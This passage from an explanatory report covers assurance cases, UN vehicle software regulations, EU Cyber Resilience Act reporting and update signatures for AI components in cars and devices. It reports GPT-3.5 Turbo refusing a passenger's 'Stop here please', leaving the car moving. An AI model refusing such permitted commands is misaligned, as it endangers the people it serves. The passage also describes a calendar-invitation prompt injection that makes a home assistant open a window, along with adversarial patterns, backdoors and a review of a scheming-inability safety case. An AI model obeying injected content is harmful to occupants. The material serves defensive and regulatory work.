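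Many of the gaps arise because two companies share the work. Feakins and colleagues call the model provider's work upstream and the carmaker's downstream. The provider chooses the training data, trains the model and can test it for generally harmful behaviour. The carmaker chooses a model, writes its instructions, tests it in the vehicle and monitors it. Carmakers are used to tracing a component's development from its data to its final tests, but they cannot do this with a general-purpose model from another company. The researchers do not settle what each company owes the other, or whether a carmaker could have duties under the AI Act that it cannot fulfil without access to the model.

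For security, a contract could settle part of this by requiring the provider to supply results of attack tests on the exact version in the car and to give notice before changing it. The carmaker would remain responsible for permissions, checks and everything that happens after the model's output. If the provider refuses, the carmaker can still build an argument that assumes an attacker controls the model, as with unlocking. That argument is harder to make for steering, where fixed rules are less useful.

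### Can confidence be a number?

Several methods combine the doubts about each part of an argument into a single figure for the whole. With a Bayesian network, engineers assign a probability to each piece of evidence and specify how the claims combine, and software calculates the resulting probability of each claim. The unlocking argument needs four claims to be true. If engineers have 95% confidence in each and treat the doubts as independent, their confidence in the main claim is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The calculation is useful for showing how small doubts add up, but it still depends on the engineers' judgement that each claim deserves 95% confidence.

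*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares the work that three such methods require. One uses a Bayesian network. In another, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, engineers state both whether they accept a claim and how sure they are. In the third, Certus, they can use words such as "low" or "certain". For an argument with about 350 elements, close to the average size of six published cases, the estimates were 14 hours for the Bayesian network, 26 for Dempster-Shafer and 13 for Certus.

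These figures are estimates from a model of the work, not measured times. Diemert and Weber assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine, and they describe both values as intuition. They also assumed that software would supply default settings for four steps in five. Without defaults, Certus, their own method, would need more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian network. The comparison does not cover the methods' accuracy.

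Accuracy is the more serious problem. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe Graydon and Holloway's attempt to reproduce published examples of such calculations. They had little success, and some of their results were implausible. Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who work on real assurance cases. Most preferred methods without numbers, most commonly review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. Before asking for a percentage, an approval authority would be wise to ask the maker which claim it trusts least and why.

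### When safety and security depend on each other

A safety case for automatic braking assumes that the brake commands are genuine, and only security evidence can justify that assumption. The cybersecurity case takes its severity ratings from the safety analysis, which covers what happens if the brakes fail at motorway speed. A change to either case can therefore invalidate the other.

A measure that improves security can also make a vehicle less safe. In Feakins and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to the command "Stop here please" by saying it could not assist with the request, which would have left the car moving. The other three models chose to stop. Developers train models to refuse some requests to prevent misuse. This was one answer from an old model, and the safeguard was aimed at misuse in general rather than at intruders. But a carmaker could cause the same failure by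 making its assistant more likely to refuse commands that look injected.

The unlocking argument contains a similar conflict. For security, the check should block unlocking if a signal is missing. But after a crash, signals may well be missing when rescuers need the doors open. Huang points out that such a check can only block actions, not trigger a required one. The maker could let the crash sensor unlock the doors without involving the assistant, but an attacker might then forge the crash signal, so the security team would have to add this route to its own case.

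### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Critics argue that people who set out to show that a product is safe will notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Their best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this confirmation bias central to her criticism of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, acknowledge this risk.

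Collecting evidence before writing the argument can make the bias worse. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, warn that engineers who work in this order tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have. A team with 300 sign tests and no review of the routes to the door locks might write a case that is mostly about signs. Loba and colleagues recommend developing the argument together with the product from the start.

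Independent review is one answer to the critics. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of the case that an AI model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Among other gaps, they found that the tests observed behaviour in particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked the capability altogether. A reviewer could make the same objection to a carmaker that tested 300 signs and claimed that no sign would work. But outside reviewers often see a product only when it is nearly finished and changes are expensive.

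Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for objections, called defeaters, part of writing the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for engineers to look for them actively, including by constructing counter-cases, which argue the opposite of the main claim. Engineers record each defeater and their response to it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that they must then defeat it, reduce its effect or openly accept it as a remaining risk. If they can do none of these for a serious doubt, the case has failed. For the car, engineers building a counter-case would start from the claim that a sign can open the doors and look for the easiest way to do it.

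Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found in *Defeater Cards* that engineers often record defeaters inconsistently and without reasons, which lets a maker create false confidence. For example, a maker could list 50 trivial objections, answer them all and report that no doubts remain. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard record of who raised each defeater, why it matters, which part of the product it affects and what risk remains after the response. They have tried this record in two case studies but have not yet tested whether it improves decisions.

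Independent review and defeaters seem more useful together than separately, because a reviewer with a full list of defeaters can see which objections the maker never considered. A carmaker could encourage reviewers to look for missing objections by paying them for each serious defeater they add, and by giving them access to the design while there is still time to change it.

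## What keeps the assurance valid after sale?

An assurance case covers one version of a product and the attacks its writers knew about. After the sale, makers change the software and attackers find new methods, so the evidence gradually loses value. UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to check whether each software update affects a vehicle's type approval, but it does not explain how to tell whether a retrained model still resists attack. Since September 2026, makers of most other connected products sold in the EU have had to report exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but neither these rules nor Regulation No. 156 sets a deadline for fixing them.

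### Updates under UN Regulation No. 156

UN Regulation No. 156, like No. 155, requires an audit, a three-year certificate and a sampled test on a vehicle, but its audit covers the maker's software update management system. Glama, an online software directory, hosts a copy of the original text, *UN Regulation No. 156*. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the EU has applied the regulation since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers send out updates that affect approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to new types generally.

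Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, describes the aim as ensuring that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval. To make this checkable, the regulation introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* gives the example of steering, which UN Regulation No. 79 covers. A single number identifies all the software that contributes to the approved steering characteristics, however many ECUs it runs on. An inspector can read the number through the diagnostic port. The maker keeps a register that links it to each software version and to data for checking that the files are unaltered, such as a hash (a short fingerprint of a file).

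The number was optional in the original regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's World Forum adopted a new series of amendments in November 2025, with no votes against. According to a later document on how to interpret them, makers who update registered vehicles must assign a number for every approval they assess during the process, unless they plan no updates for that system.

Before each update, the maker must assess and record which systems the update affects, whether it changes anything the authority relied on for approval, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether existing test results still cover the vehicle. If the update affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documentation, the maker notifies the authority, which either accepts that the existing approval still holds or asks for a further test report.

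### A retrained pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector to work better at dusk and changes nothing else. UN Regulation No. 156 defines software as data as well as instructions, so the new weights clearly count as an update, whereas under the Cyber Resilience Act a maker could argue that weights are not code. The carmaker finds that automatic braking and lane keeping both use the camera. It repeats the braking tests, and the car passes.

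Resistance to attack is harder to deal with. The braking approval never required a test with printed patterns, so the authority has no result from such a test that could become outdated. The duty under No. 155 to report changes in cybersecurity performance helps little, because the maker can discover such a change only by repeating attack tests that nobody has required.

The change will not show in the identification number either. The original text requires a new number only if the modification leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker decides that it leads to neither, two cars can show the same number but run different detectors. A report on attack tests should therefore give the hash of the model file.

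The table gives one reasonable division of the earlier evidence, assuming that only the weights changed.

| Earlier evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM check, code analysis, fuzzing | Keep | The code is the same |
| Penetration test of gateway and interfaces | Keep | The routes into the car are the same |
| Review of training data | Repeat for new data | New images may carry a backdoor |
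| Accuracy without an attack | Repeat in full | Testers need it as a baseline |
| Attacks on recorded images | Repeat in full, with patterns designed on the new model | Old patterns may fail while new ones work |
| Printed patterns on a test track | Repeat a sample | Costly, but only these tests involve the real camera and car |
| Update signature and fallback | Repeat briefly | The package is new |

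Developers often change the model's structure or the library that runs it at the same time, and then some of the code tests need repeating too.

Track tests limit how often a maker can retest. In the earlier calculation, 300 failed attacks put the success rate below about 1%, but those trials were on the old model and don't count for the new one. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours for 42 drives past altered signs. At that rate, 300 drives would take over 14 hours per car. A maker could manage that for two releases a year but hardly for weekly ones.

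Tests on recorded images can help decide when a track campaign is worth the money. If 40 of 1,000 patterns fooled the old detector and 60 of 1,000 comparable patterns fool the new one, the rate has risen from 4% to 6%. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1000) ≈ 0.0097,

or about one percentage point, so the rise is roughly two standard errors and probably real. With 100 patterns each, four successes against six would mean very little. The comparison is only fair if the maker keeps these patterns out of the training data.

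Testers should also deliberately interrupt the update. No. 156 requires a car to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, when an over-the-air update fails. If the retraining fixed a weakness, an attacker can bring back the weak model by making the update fail. A common defence is to allow the old version only until the new one has started properly, then advance a counter in the chip to block the old version.

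UN groups are still working on how to approve updates for cars already on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* describes a 2026 plan to add software identification numbers to UN rules, including those for braking, lane keeping and driver assistance. A maker could obtain separate approvals for the software on registered and new vehicles, without duplicate tests where possible. The plan originally included Regulation No. 155, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* reports that the cybersecurity group decided to remove it. An update that changes only a model's resistance to attack may therefore not change any of these numbers.

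### Monitoring and reporting

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to keep monitoring vehicles after registration and to be able to detect attacks using vehicle data and logs. At least once a year, they must report the results to the authority and confirm that their security measures still work. If the measures no longer work, the authority can demand improvements.

Logs are useful for detecting break-ins, which tend to leave odd messages on the car's internal network, but the log looks normal when a car misses a doctored stop sign. To notice such attacks, the maker would need to save images from suspicious moments, such as when the stored map shows a stop sign and the camera system detects none. Saving them takes storage and raises privacy questions, because the images show other people.

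For other connected products, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Makers report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
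|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The final report on a vulnerability has no due date until a corrective measure exists. For a learned component, a fix could take a long time because retraining may not remove the weakness.

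*CRA-Meldepflicht* (2026) points out that the reporting duty also covers machines that customers already own. The Act's duty to fix vulnerabilities generally applies only to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. If burglars are exploiting a flaw in a camera sold in 2024, the maker must therefore report it, but the Act does not oblige the maker to fix the flaw.

For newer products, the maker must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. This support period should be longer if buyers can reasonably expect longer use, as with a hallway camera that may stay up for ten years. Buyers must be able to see the period's end date when they buy.

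It is too early to judge how well the reporting works. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade on 4 November but gives no number of notifications. On 1 December, heise online (2026) reported that the German government's first review had found the reporting process running, with work still to do on testing bodies and capacity. The day before the reporting duty began, the trade association Bitkom (2026) reported that only three in ten companies were prepared. When figures appear, a low count might mean that there were few attacks or that few makers know how to report them.

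### Does a printed pattern count as an exploited vulnerability?

The Act's definition, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. ENISA's factsheet repeats the general idea but mentions neither adversarial examples nor prompt injection.

Researchers who wear a printed shirt to hide from their own camera do not meet this definition, because they are not malicious and the camera is theirs. A burglar who wears the same shirt probably does, because the weakness is in the camera's model and the burglar used that weakness to change what the camera did. The maker could object that the burglar never touched the system and only stood in front of it, but that objection seems weak for the same reason.

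Finding evidence of an attack is the bigger problem. A camera that detects nobody may not save a clip, and if it does, the maker has to decide whether the person's shirt was designed to fool the camera or just had a bold pattern. The 24-hour reporting period starts when the maker becomes aware of the exploitation, so the maker needs a rule for when a customer's complaint that the camera missed someone becomes a suspected attack.

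Prompt injection leaves better traces. If a stranger's calendar invitation makes a home assistant open a window, the assistant's records may contain both the invitation and the tool call. If a criminal uses this method, that should count as active exploitation, and perhaps also as a severe incident, since it compromises the integrity of the product. The device maker cannot simply pass the matter to the language model's supplier, because the device maker let the assistant open windows without a separate check. The European Commission could remove much of the doubt by adding one example of each attack to its guidance.

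### Why repairs take longer than discoveries

Researchers now find flaws much faster than developers repair them. By mid-November 2026 they had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. Some of those reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger does not yet show.

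A browser's developer can fix its own code and send the update to most users within days, but a fix for a car's Bluetooth software has to pass through several companies. Suppose the software's developer takes two weeks to write the fix, the supplier of the infotainment unit takes six to build and test it, and the carmaker takes eight to test it in each model. The first car gets the fix after 16 weeks. If the developer publishes it straight away, attackers can compare the old and new code, find the flaw, and use it against cars during the remaining 14 weeks.

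The carmaker also has to complete the No. 156 assessment, and may have to wait for the authority if the update affects the approval. Some of this delay is reasonable, since a bad brake update could cause a crash. ECUs that cannot receive updates over the air need a workshop visit, which owners put off. After the 2015 Jeep hack, Fiat Chrysler offered owners the repair on a USB stick, but it also had the attack blocked on the mobile network, which protected cars whose owners did nothing. Makers that run their own cloud services can often block attacks in a similar way until the repair is installed.

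Some products will never get a fix. Forescout found flaws in network software, some of which runs in discontinued devices, and nobody may be left to build an update for them. The owner can then only disconnect or replace the device.

The quickest repair for a learned component is often to restrict it or switch it off. A carmaker that learns of a pattern that fakes speed limit signs could switch off sign recognition within days and retrain the model over the following months. But switching it off changes a function that drivers rely on and that the authority may have approved, so the change needs the same assessment as any other update.

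### Signatures on hardware that lasts 15 years

All of these repairs require the device to recognise a genuine update. The maker computes a hash of the update file and signs it with a private key. The device computes the hash of the file it received, uses the matching public key to check the signature against that hash, and installs the file only if the check succeeds. Chip makers usually put the public key, or its hash, in memory that nobody can rewrite, along with the start-up code that performs the first check.

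No update can change the car's start-up code, which stops an intruder from swapping the signature key but also stops the maker from replacing the signature algorithm. If someone learns to forge signatures, the car will accept an altered pedestrian detector as genuine. A chip chosen in 2026 might go into cars built until 2035, some of which will still be on the road in 2050.

Post-quantum algorithms, designed to resist quantum computers, do not always fit on old chips. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, whereas the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum signature standard, needs 2,420 bytes for the signature and 1,312 for the public key. As a partial fix, the maker can update later stages of the software to require a second, post-quantum signature. An attacker who can forge the old signature then has to replace those stages first, which is much harder if they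 can be changed only through a cable.

AI has made it harder to predict how long a cryptographic algorithm will stay secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a July attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the argument that this is an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway. That is true for chips still being designed, but the maker of a car sold in 2020 has already chosen its algorithms.

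*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that the two companies' unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected.

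The joint statement does not show that anyone can forge a car's updates. The weaknesses may concern encryption rather than signatures, in which case an attacker might read private data but could not install software. But a carmaker with elliptic-curve keys in its chips cannot rule out a problem, and it cannot test the claim. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running its code, but not while the code is secret.

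On 3 December, NIST expressed continued confidence in its standards in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), after assessing results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published three days earlier. The statement supports using ML-DSA, which is based on lattices, in new devices, but it is weak evidence about the older signatures in devices already sold. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, also found that the results do not break ML-DSA, but it expects the new attack to improve.

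Relying on any single algorithm therefore seems unwise for a chip that has to last until 2050. Makers could require two signatures, one from ML-DSA and one from a scheme based only on hash functions, so that an attacker would have to break both. This uses more memory and slows start-up, which matters more in a cheap camera than in a car. For products already sold, makers should list which algorithm each device's start-up code uses, whether an update can change it, and through which interfaces the device accepts new software. If researchers later report that an algorithm is broken, a maker with this list can find the affected models the same day and restrict those interfaces first.
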